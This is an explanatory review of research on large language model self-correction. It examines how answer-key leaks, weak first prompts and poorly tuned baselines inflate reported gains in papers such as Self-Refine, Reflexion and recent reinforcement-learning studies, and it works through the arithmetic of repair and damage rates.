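# Why reported self-correction gains often vanish under stricter experimental controls

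## What a self-correction experiment measures

In research on large language models, self-correction means a model revising an answer it has already given. A developer can prompt a revision without retraining the model, by showing it its first answer and asking it to look for mistakes. Since 2023, many papers have reported that a second pass like this improves a model's answers, in some cases by twenty points or more. Other researchers reran several of these experiments under stricter controls and found smaller gains, no gains, or losses. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Zhang (2026) argues in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a system that revises automatically may replace an answer with a worse one, and no user compares the two.

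### The loop on one question

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, illustrate the loop with a school arithmetic problem. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice the siblings' combined salary. The task is to find the total for all three. The model's first answer correctly calculates $10,000 for the brother, $15,000 for the siblings together and $30,000 for the mother, but gives $30,000 as the total. The experimenters then send a fixed prompt: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replies that the sum should include everyone. Finally, the experimenters prompt it to improve its answer based on those problems, and it gives the correct total, $45,000.

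A self-correction loop consists of a first answer, feedback, and a revised answer. An experimenter can run it once or repeat it up to some limit. Some methods skip the written feedback and ask for a better answer.

The example makes the method look better than it is because the first answer was wrong, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A test set also contains questions that the model got right the first time, and these get the same prompt, worded as if there were problems to find. Each question therefore falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, or right then wrong. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong.

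### The papers that made the idea popular

Three papers from March 2023 did most to spread the idea, and they tested rather different things.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. Examples in the prompt showed the model how to give feedback that names a particular fault and proposes a concrete fix. They reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks and several OpenAI models, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The largest gain, from 25.4% to 74.6% in dialogue, is a preference share.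 Judges chose between the two versions, so the figures add up to 100. This is a real result, but it isn't equivalent to solving 49 more problems in every hundred, so an average over both kinds of score is hard to interpret.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested agents, which are models that act over many steps. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note stays in the prompt for the next try. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld. It gained 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and solved 91% of the Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The method for detecting failure differed by task. In the simulator, one version used a simple rule that flagged an attempt if it ran past 30 actions or kept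 repeating the same action with the same result. For code, the model wrote up to six tests and ran them. For HotpotQA, the experimenters compared the model's answer with the correct one. The tests made a large difference on 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language, where the full method raised accuracy from 60% to 68% but the version without tests lowered it to 52%.

Kim and colleagues designed their loop, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), mainly to operate a computer. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small browser tasks, their agent outscored a model trained on 12,000 expert demonstrations. They also reported gains on eight reasoning benchmarks. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, they reported a rise from 77.95% to 85.43% in runs where the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one.

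### Where the feedback comes from

All of this is called self-correction, but the information the model receives varies enormously. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named the purest case intrinsic self-correction, where the model has only the question, its own answer and its own abilities. They also ask why a model that can find the right answer didn't give it the first time. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. That is plainly true for some tasks. Checking that an arithmetic expression equals 24 takes less work than finding one that does, and a model can check a list of politicians born in New York name by name. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubt that it is true for most other tasks.

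Tools give the model information it did not have. For example, a code interpreter can report that a program crashed, a search engine can return a document that contradicts the answer, and a proof assistant can reject a step.

Another model can also supply the feedback, and the outcome then depends on which model helps which. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two open models solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's worked solutions in view. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, only slightly above what Llama 3.2 had scored alone.

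Finally, the feedback can come from the correct answers, as in the HotpotQA runs. Researchers call this signal an oracle label. It is rarely available outside benchmarks, because a person who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

### Three questions behind one claim

Kamoi and colleagues found that papers on self-correction often leave their research question unclear. They distinguish three questions. Can a model improve on its best first answer using only its own abilities? Can it do so with outside help? Is the final result better than what other methods achieve?

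A single paper can shift from one question to another. In arithmetic, Kim and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers, which bears on whether a model can improve on itself. On the browser tasks, they compared their agent with rival systems, which bears on whether the method is worth using. Success in one comparison is weak evidence of success in the other. A model may improve on its own first answer and still do worse than a method that uses less compute. An agent that heavily revises a weak first draft may beat every rival, but that would not show that revision improves good answers.

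Kamoi and colleagues use "best" to mean a first answer that the model produced with a sound prompt and every resource that the correction step can use. A method that consults a search engine only while revising fails this standard, because the model could have searched before it answered. A method that uses a code interpreter only while revising can still meet it, because there is nothing to run until the model has written some code. When an experiment compares self-correction with other methods, the quality of the first answer does not matter, but the other methods must be strong.

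### The arithmetic of repair and damage

Whichever question an experiment addresses, the change in accuracy between first and revised answers obeys a simple identity. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, is wrong, and revision repairs some of it, which adds (1 − *a*) × repair rate to accuracy. Revision also spoils some of the right answers, which subtracts *a* × damage rate. Questions that stay right or stay wrong change nothing. Hence:

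**change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate**

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones. Zhang and Reitich each write out the identity or an equivalent, as does *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026). Reitich stresses that the identity is bookkeeping. It holds exactly for any set of questions on which the experimenter grades both answers by the same rule.

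Revision can lower a model's accuracy even when it is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right at the first attempt, and revision then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. That fixes 20 answers but spoils 45, leaving 875 right, a loss of 2.5 percentage points.

To come out ahead, the repair rate must exceed the damage rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy that multiplier is nine. It climbs steeply as models improve:

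| First-answer accuracy | Repair rate needed, as a multiple of the damage rate | Net change with 20% repair and 5% damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +7.5 points |
| 75% | 3 | +1.25 points |
| 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | −3.75 points |

If a model starts at 95% accuracy, a damage rate above one in 19 lowers its overall accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer.

In Zhang's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller started at 17.4% accuracy and the larger at 89.3%. The tasks differ, so these results can't be used to rank the two models. The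 17.4% score is also suspiciously low for a model of that size on school math, and some of the corrected answers may have been ones that the grading program could not read the first time. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning.

Stronger models may also repair a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker ones repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. At 94% accuracy, a model that repairs 16.7% of its errors loses the entire gain if it also changes just over 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but it is plausible that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct.

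*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives how repeated rounds affect accuracy on a single question, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer and that the repair and damage rates stay constant. The chance of a right answer converges to the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With 20% repair and 5% damage, the limit is 80%. If those rates applied to every question, a model that began at 50% accuracy would rise towards 80%, and one that began at 90% would fall towards it, to 87.5% after one round and 85.6% after two. Not all real loops fit these assumptions. Self-Refine, for example, keeps the whole history in the prompt.

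The identity also shows that before-and-after scores alone don't determine how many answers were repaired or spoiled. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich points out that those totals fit anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled answers. The repair rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and finding it requires a log that pairs the first and second answers to each question.

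Two cautions apply to repair and damage rates. First, a model can repair an answer by guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a four-option question, a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. On a yes-or-no question, every switch away from a wrong answer is a repair. The study also told five models whether each first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection, so failure to detect errors was part of the problem, but the models often failed to correct answers they had been told were wrong. Second, the rates depend on the experimental set-up as well as the model. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the more forcefully worded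 ones increased damage more than repair.

### Other methods and other explanations

The model's first answer is a weak baseline because it takes only one call to the model, while one round of the self-correction loop takes three and two rounds take five. A fair baseline should also use several calls. Self-consistency does this by sampling several independent answers to the same question and returning the most common one, with no criticism step. It suits tasks whose answers are short enough to match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

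Best-of-N also samples N answers, but a model or checker chooses the best one. It works for essays and programs, where samples rarely match exactly, but its results are limited by how well the model or checker chooses. Neither method revises its answers, so if either one matches a self-correction loop with the same compute, the loop's criticism has added no benefit over sampling.

Held-out tasks are tasks that played no part in designing the method. Researchers try several prompts, stopping rules and thresholds, and the version that scores best on the questions used to choose it may have done so partly by luck. Testing it on new questions reveals this, but those questions need to resemble the ones the method will be used on. Reitich found that repair and damage rates from one sample predicted accuracy well on new problems from the same source, but could be misleading when the mix of problem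 types changed.

Grading can create a gain too. Chen and colleagues examined 12 model-task combinations in which the grading program often failed to find an answer in the model's text. In these, changes in whether the program could find an answer affected the score more than changes in the answers themselves. A gain can therefore have several explanations other than self-correction improving the answers, and each needs its own check.

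| Check | False gain that it catches |
|---|---|
| Remove the correct answers from the loop | Revision looks safe because the correct answers protected every right first answer |
| Give the first attempt the same instructions and information | Revision only makes up for a poor first prompt or a missing document |
| Compare at equal cost | Extra samples would have bought the same improvement |
| Inspect the grading | The second answer is easier to read or more pleasing to a judge, but no more correct |
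| Repeat the runs, and include one with feedback that cannot help | Random variation, or a second attempt of any kind, produces the rise |
| Test on held-out tasks | The gain exists only on the questions that guided the choice of method |

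## Removing the correct answers from the loop

Kim and colleagues used oracle stopping in the runs behind their reported mathematics gain, meaning that they used the answer key to decide when to end revision. Even though the model never sees the key, accuracy cannot fall under this practice, however badly the model revises.

### Why the score cannot fall

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
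2. A program compares the answer with the key. If the two match, the loop ends and the answer counts as final.
3. If they differ, the model criticises its answer and writes a new one, and the program compares again. This repeats until the answer matches or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

A right first answer never reaches the third step. The model gets no chance to spoil it, so the damage rate is zero by construction, and the identity for the change in accuracy loses its second term:

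**change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate**

As before, *a* is the share of first answers that are right. Neither factor can be negative. The change is zero for a model whose criticism is useless, and also for a model that would have made every right answer wrong, because the loop never gives it a right answer to revise.

The program also keeps any answer that becomes correct during revision, so later rounds cannot make it wrong again. If revision corrects a share *r*₁ of the wrong answers in the first round and a share *r*₂ of the remaining ones in the second, accuracy after two rounds is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂). Another round can only raise this figure or leave it unchanged.

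The model in the earlier example gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and its revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If every question goes through revision, the model has 875 right answers after one round and about 856 after two. With oracle stopping, the same model and prompts produce 920 and then 936. The gap after one round consists entirely of the 45 right answers that revision spoils without oracle stopping.

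### The same loop with and without the key

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported gains. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options per question) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, without access to Wikipedia. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random 200 questions from each of the first two sets. The prompts came mostly from the original papers. The loop ran for at most two rounds and, when the key was available, stopped once an answer was correct. Without the key, every question went through both rounds.

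| Model and benchmark | First answers | Two rounds at most, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
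| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the key, all six scores rose. Without it, all six ended below the first answers.

Some of these losses are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 lost a single question on HotpotQA, and GPT-4 lost four out of 200 on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 lost 1.2 points, while the first-answer accuracy of a slightly older GPT-3.5 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.91 points. It is safer to read these results as "no gain" than as harm. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K, from 191 correct answers to 178, is harder to dismiss, and GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to attribute to chance.

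For accuracy on CommonSenseQA to fall from 75.8% to 41.8%, revision must have spoiled at least 45% of the right answers, and more if it repaired any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the false options in CommonSenseQA often sound relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When the experimenters asked for problems with this answer, it replied that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition". If the program had checked the first answer against the answer key, it would have stopped there and never asked for problems.

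The prompt presumes that there is a problem to find, so its wording might have caused the drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried two more neutral versions with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. One asked the model to determine whether its answer was correct and to look for problems only if it was wrong. The other asked it to verify the answer and explain. Across all three prompts and both rounds, accuracy stayed between 74.4% and 75.5%, against 75.9% for the first answers, so neutral wording did not fix the problem on arithmetic. They did not report the same test on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell most, so wording may still matter there. A later version of the paper extended the experiments to GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, whose accuracy also fell when the correct answers were not used to guide self-correction.

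Kim and colleagues found the same reversal in their own method and reported it in an appendix. Without the answer key, their loop lowered accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks. GSM8K fell from 77.95% to 72.83%, and CommonSenseQA from 64.56% to 46.06%. The exception, StrategyQA, rose from 48.42% to 48.81%, a gain of one question if the test had 254, as the percentages suggest. They also combined the loop with two kinds of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, on five arithmetic benchmarks. The loop raised accuracy in all ten combinations when it used the key and lowered it in all ten when it didn't.

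These figures describe models from 2023, and Huang and colleagues limited their claim to models of that time by ending their title with "Yet". *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a 2025 benchmark, found that correction methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but added little to models already built for reasoning. The benchmark includes methods that use outside information or extra training as well as intrinsic self-correction, so it does not repeat the 2023 experiments. Newer models may well damage fewer correct answers when they revise, but a loop with oracle stopping could not show this, because it reports zero damage for every model.

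### A guesser with the answer key

To work out how much of the gain on CommonSenseQA could come from the answer key alone, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses. The guesser starts from the model's first answers. Whenever an answer doesn't match the key, it picks at random among the options it has not yet tried.

A wrong first answer leaves four options, so the first guess is right a quarter of the time. A second guess has three options to choose from and is right a third of the time. From GPT-3.5's 75.8%, this gives:

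- after one round, 75.8 + 24.2 ÷ 4 = 81.85%
- after two rounds, 81.85 + 18.15 ÷ 3 = 87.9%

Two rounds of guessing fix half of all wrong answers, and four rounds fix all of them. The formula printed in the paper starts by dividing by five, but the paper's results match the calculation above. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by reading the question and criticising its own reasoning, a gain of 13.9 points. Guessing accounts for 12.1 of those points, and the model's criticism fixed about 22 more answers than guessing did, out of 1,221 questions.

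GPT-4 did worse than the guesser. Two rounds of guessing would raise accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, whereas GPT-4's revisions raised it to 85.5%. GPT-4 corrected seven of its 36 wrong answers, while guessing would correct 18 on average. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the guesser never repeats an answer that was marked wrong, while GPT-4 could keep its answer. But a guesser that picks from all five options each time would still reach 88.5%.

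Telling a model that its answer is wrong provides more information when there are fewer options. On a yes-or-no question, it reveals the correct answer. StrategyQA consists of such questions, so a program that flipped each rejected answer would score 100% after one round. Kim and colleagues reported 61.81% on StrategyQA using the answer key in the correction loop.

Random guessing is not a useful control on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number. A suitable control is a plain retry, in which the model answers the question again without criticism and stops by the same rule. If the loop with criticism beats the plain retry, the answer key cannot explain the difference, because both used it.

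Shinn and colleagues built this comparison into their code for HotpotQA. The code can retry a question with no information about the last attempt, with the reasoning from that attempt, or with the model's written reflection on it. In their paper, plain retries solved none of the questions that the agent had missed at first, and reflection added 8 points over showing the last attempt alone. This is evidence that written reflection helps a model use a failure signal, though that doesn't help anyone who lacks the signal. The test also used only 100 questions, and it is odd that plain retries never succeeded, since the experimenters sampled answers with enough randomness for them to vary.

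### Less visible leaks

A stopping rule is the easiest place to find the answer key, but the key can affect a result in other ways.

In Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, an exact-match check against the answer key told the agent whether it had succeeded, and the agent retried each failed question until it succeeded or had failed three times in a row. They describe the agent as correcting its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent doesn't read the answer, but the success or failure signal comes from it. They are stricter about programming, where they criticise rival systems for relying on ground-truth tests and have the model write its own. On HotpotQA, the scores of all six reported combinations of model and agent rose by 12 to 25 points, but none could have fallen because the agent retried only failed questions.

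An experimenter can run every question through every round and count it as solved if any answer was right. This gives the same score as oracle stopping, except that the experimenter uses the answer key to pick the round afterwards instead of to end the loop. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and each round is an independent fresh draw. Its accuracy is 60% in every round, yet 93.6% of questions will have at least one right answer within three rounds. Plots can hide this kind of scoring. For example, Shinn and colleagues' chart for the household tasks shows the cumulative share solved, which cannot fall from one round to the next.

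An experiment may tell the model that it is wrong only when it is. The loop may run for a fixed number of rounds, but wrong answers get a message such as "this is incorrect, try again" while right ones get a neutral message or none. The model then has a reason to change only its wrong answers, where a change can't lower its score. Testing revision only on questions that the model first got wrong has the same effect. Either design can test whether a model can fix an error once someone has pointed it out, as long as the paper presents the result that way. A fair test of self-correction gives the model the same message for every question.

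Some studies use the test questions to choose the prompt or the number of rounds. The answer key then guides one choice for the whole benchmark, which gives away less than using it on each question. In Huang and colleagues' prompt test, the best of the six combinations of prompt and round scored 1.1 points higher than the worst. Kim and colleagues limited one step of their browser agent to three repeats because that worked best on MiniWoB++, the benchmark on which they reported the agent's success. They also dropped a step for one task after finding that it made the agent press the wrong button. This is ordinary engineering, and its effect may be small, but the resulting scores are not a clean test of the design. Huang and colleagues argue that self-correction is no longer intrinsic when its prompt comes from such a search, and that the same search could have improved the first prompt. The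 remedy is to make these choices on separate questions.

| Leak | Signs in the paper | Signs in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle stopping | Revision continues "until correct"; no right answer is ever spoiled | The loop's exit condition calls the grader |
| Exact-match feedback | A "success signal" or "reward" on a question-answering task | The input to the next round depends on the key |
| Best round per question | "Solved within *k* rounds"; a curve that never dips | The score takes the maximum over rounds for each question |
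| Selective "wrong" messages | Two feedback templates, or a test set of failed questions only | A correctness check selects the prompt |
| Choices made on test questions | The best round or prompt appears, with no separate development set | A script ranks settings by test score |

Anyone with the code can check for the first four by splitting it into two programs. The first program receives the questions without the answers, runs a fixed procedure and saves the output of every round. The second has the answers and grades one round, chosen in advance, for all questions. If the first program cannot run without the answers, something in the loop depended on them. The split does not catch choices that someone made earlier by looking at test scores, which only fresh questions can reveal.

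Without the code, a reader depends on what the paper discloses and where. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections. Kim and colleagues published the unfavourable runs, but in an appendix, while their main text contrasts their method with Reflexion by saying that Reflexion needs feedback about success on each task. Later papers can also repeat headline results without the conditions behind them. For example, *MAR* (2025), which presents a method that builds on Reflexion, introduces Reflexion by citing its "substantial gains" on HotpotQA. When a new paper builds on an older result, the older experiment needs the same check.

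### When the signal is real

Some users can check whether an answer is right. A programmer may have tests, and a mathematician may have a proof checker. In a simpler case from Kamoi and colleagues, anyone can check whether a sentence contains five required words without knowing a solution in advance. An experiment meant to reflect such uses should include the check.

Using even a full answer key can be legitimate. Huang and colleagues note that someone may know an answer and want the reasoning that leads to it. For example, a teacher may be preparing worked solutions, or a developer may have a model write many solutions to problems with known answers and keep the successful ones as training material.

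The test is whether the signal would exist when the system is used. Exact-match feedback on HotpotQA fails this test because users have no answer key. The household tasks are less clear-cut. A deployed agent could apply the simple rule that flagged failed attempts, but the experimenters also reset the simulated home to its starting state after each failure. A robot in a real home would have to start its second attempt with whatever changes the first had made.

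The signal also has to be as unreliable in the experiment as it will be in use. People often tell a chatbot that it has made a mistake, and sometimes they are wrong. Suppose that users object to every wrong answer and to 20% of right ones, and that the model gives up a quarter of the right answers they object to. The damage rate is then 5%. The model with 900 right answers out of 1,000 again spoils 45 of them and, with a 20% repair rate, fixes 20 wrong ones, so the total is again 875. An experiment that used the answer key in place of these users would have given a total of 920.

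Kamoi and colleagues classify the arithmetic runs of Kim and colleagues and the question-answering runs of Shinn and colleagues as unrealistic because they use oracle labels. They hold that such designs cannot answer any of their three research questions about self-correction, and their checklist for new studies requires leaving out oracle information. This is right for claims that a model can correct itself, but runs with the correct answers can still show how much a perfect checker would help. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% with the correct answers in the loop and 74.7% without them, so a perfect checker would have added up to 9.6 points to that loop's score. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that the model can often reach the right answer if something reliable guides it. On multiple-choice questions, however, such runs don't show even the value of a perfect checker to the model,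 since random guessing with one scores 100% after four rounds.

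## Giving the first answer the same instructions and information

An experiment can produce a false gain even if it doesn't use the answer key during correction, because the correction prompt may include a requirement that the first prompt left out. Suppose someone asks a model for a product description and then asks it to check whether the description mentions the price. The second version will mention the price more often than the first, but only because the model followed a new instruction, which it probably would have followed at the start.

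Huang and colleagues explain this by treating feedback as an additional prompt. The model fits its first answer to the first prompt and its revised answer to both prompts. Feedback that adds something the task needs improves the revised answer. But if the first prompt was already complete, the feedback may add nothing useful and lead the model away from a good answer.

In a hypothetical test, a model gets 600 of 1,000 tasks right. It fails 200 only because the first prompt omits a requirement, and another 200 because they are hard. The correction prompt states the requirement, so revision fixes 180 of the failures caused by the omission and 20 of the hard tasks. It also spoils 5% of the right answers, which is 30. The total rises to 770, an apparent gain of 17 percentage points. If the first prompt also states the requirement and the model always follows it, 800 first answers are right. Revision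 again fixes 20 hard tasks but spoils 40 right answers, leaving 780. This is a loss of 2 percentage points, even though the model is just as good at revising as before.

### The constrained-writing re-run

This happened with one of the tasks in *Self-Refine*. Each item lists 20 to 30 everyday words, called concepts, and the model must write coherent text that uses all of them. The score is concept coverage, the share of the listed words that appear in the text.

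The first prompt never stated that rule. It showed ten examples, each a list of concepts followed by a sentence, and then gave the new list. For a list of 30 words that included "toddler", "plaster", "priest" and "cupcake", the model wrote one sentence about a toddler on an icy deck that used 16 of the words. The feedback prompt then revealed the task by asking which concepts were missing from the sentence.

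Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt, which they describe as casually written. It contained the list of concepts and one instruction: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts." Given the same 30 words, the model wrote a paragraph using all but "rest". The researchers then applied the original correction prompts to the new first answers.

| Prompts | First answers | After correction | Change |
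|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, published result | 44.0% | 67.0% | +23.0 |
| Original prompts, re-run on GPT-3.5 | 53.0% | 61.1% | +8.1 |
| New first prompt, original correction prompts | 81.8% | 75.1% | −6.7 |

With a single call to the model, the new prompt scored 20.7 points higher than the original prompts did after seven calls. Even with the original prompts, the gain from self-correction shrank from 23.0 to 8.1 points when Huang and colleagues reran the experiment on their version of GPT-3.5.

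The re-run isn't a perfectly clean test, because the new prompt dropped the ten examples, which had shown single sentences, and asked for a paragraph. A paragraph has more room for 30 words, and concept coverage does not penalise length, but the 11 sentences that the new prompt produced would be no use to someone who needed one. The correction prompts still referred to a sentence, so part of the fall from 81.8% to 75.1% may come from the model condensing its paragraph. Even so, the original result cannot support the claim that the model improved by criticising itself, because a plain instruction achieved more.

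### Fair, unfair and unrealistic set-ups

Kamoi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tools, documents and extra training. They sort experiments by whether the first answer is the best possible with every resource the correction step can use, and by whether the correction step would be possible in real use.

| Set-up | What the correction step has | Example | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|---|
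| Fair, intrinsic | Nothing that the first step lacked | A model rereads its own arithmetic | The model can improve its answers alone |
| Fair, asymmetric | Extra information, after the first step has used all it can | A model runs the code it has drafted | Outside information helps correction |
| Unfair | Information that the first step could have used but did not | A model searches the web only while revising | At most, that the final output beats other methods |
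| Unrealistic | Information that users will not have | The loop checks answers against the key | None of the three research questions |

By this standard, the dialogue task in *Self-Refine* was also weak, like constrained writing. It had the largest reported gain, measured by having judges choose between first and revised replies. Kamoi and colleagues found in the published code that the first prompt told the model to write replies that were not interesting and not very engaging, an instruction they regard as deliberate.

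Examples in a prompt can mislead a model in the same way. In a task that involved turning positive reviews into negative ones, some examples for the first step did not match the task, while all the examples for the revision step did. A model that copies the pattern of its examples will do worse on the first step, which makes revision look more effective than it is. A reader who checked only the written instructions would miss this.

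The first answer can also lack information about the world that the correction step receives. RARR, a 2023 system, looks for evidence about a model's draft and corrects claims that conflict with it, but the model writes the draft without outside evidence. Kamoi and colleagues class this setup as unfair, along with those of two similar systems. A gain shows that documents help, but not that writing first and searching afterwards is better than searching first.

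Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that searching after the first answer can be reasonable, because a draft can suggest searches that the question alone would not. If a model's draft biography names a university, searching for the person at that university may be more useful than searching for the person's name alone. An experiment can measure this benefit by letting the model search before its first answer and again while revising, and counting only the improvement from the second search.

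Some studies train the correcting model more heavily than the model that writes the first answers, so the gain may come from the extra training. Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers to train the first-answer model too, as far as they can. They also find weak first prompts in studies where a model revises harmful answers it wasn't initially told to avoid.

After excluding unfair and unrealistic designs, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study up to 2024 in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. The finding covers older models, and a lack of evidence does not prove that self-correction fails.

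### Starting scores in reinforcement-learning papers

A weak baseline can also make training look more effective than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Papers that apply it to reasoning usually report the model's score before and after training. If the experimenters test the starting model with a poor prompt or unsuitable settings, training may only teach the model to cope with that prompt or those settings.

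In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind. They compared the papers' starting scores for Alibaba's open Qwen models with Alibaba's own figures or with a standardised evaluation by other researchers. Most of the papers' starting scores were significantly lower. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the starting model did when properly tested.

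They could only guess at the causes from the settings that each paper disclosed. A second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists these suspected faults:

- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* tested the starting model in an answer format that it had trouble following. In the usual format, the starting model outscored the trained one.
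- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* gave the starting model no worked examples, while Alibaba's higher figure came from a prompt that included some.
- *Verifree* and two other papers set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's word choices vary, at or near zero. Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 advises against zero.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reported starting scores well below those that others had measured, perhaps because of differences in temperature or prompt.

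The seventh paper was *Spurious Rewards*, in which the starting model scored 49.4%.

A weakness of comparing published scores is that better settings might raise the trained model's score as much as the starting model's, leaving the gain intact. When a reader raised this objection, the three critics agreed that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, a milder charge than saying the conclusions were false. They had also conceded in the post that comparing scores obtained with and without worked examples is not entirely fair. Settling the question requires testing both models under several prompts.

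In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In an appendix, they also tested the untrained model with five prompts. It scored 49.4% with Alibaba's default prompt, 55.8% when "Math Problem:" preceded the question, and 61.6% and 63.2% with prompts from two other research groups. It scored highest, 68.8%, with a paragraph of Latin placeholder text unrelated to mathematics.

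Shao and colleagues then trained the model under each prompt. The runs that started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% ended at similar scores, so the size of the gain depended heavily on the prompt. The next table recalculates the gains they reported with the default prompt, using 63.2% as the starting score and assuming that the trained model would score the same under either prompt.

| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 63.2% |
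|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 13.3 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 10.3 |
| Attempts chosen at random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Any answer inside a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | 0.0 |

With the last of these rewards, the trained model did no better than the untrained model with a different prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper of the same name, makes a similar adjustment. It subtracts about 15 points from each gain and concludes that this almost eliminates several of them.

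Another of the seven papers reported that training on a single example raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 36.0% to 73.6% on the same benchmark. Shao and colleagues measured that model at 36.2% without training. When they forced it to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 60.4%, although it could not run code. About 24 of the 38 points were therefore available without training.

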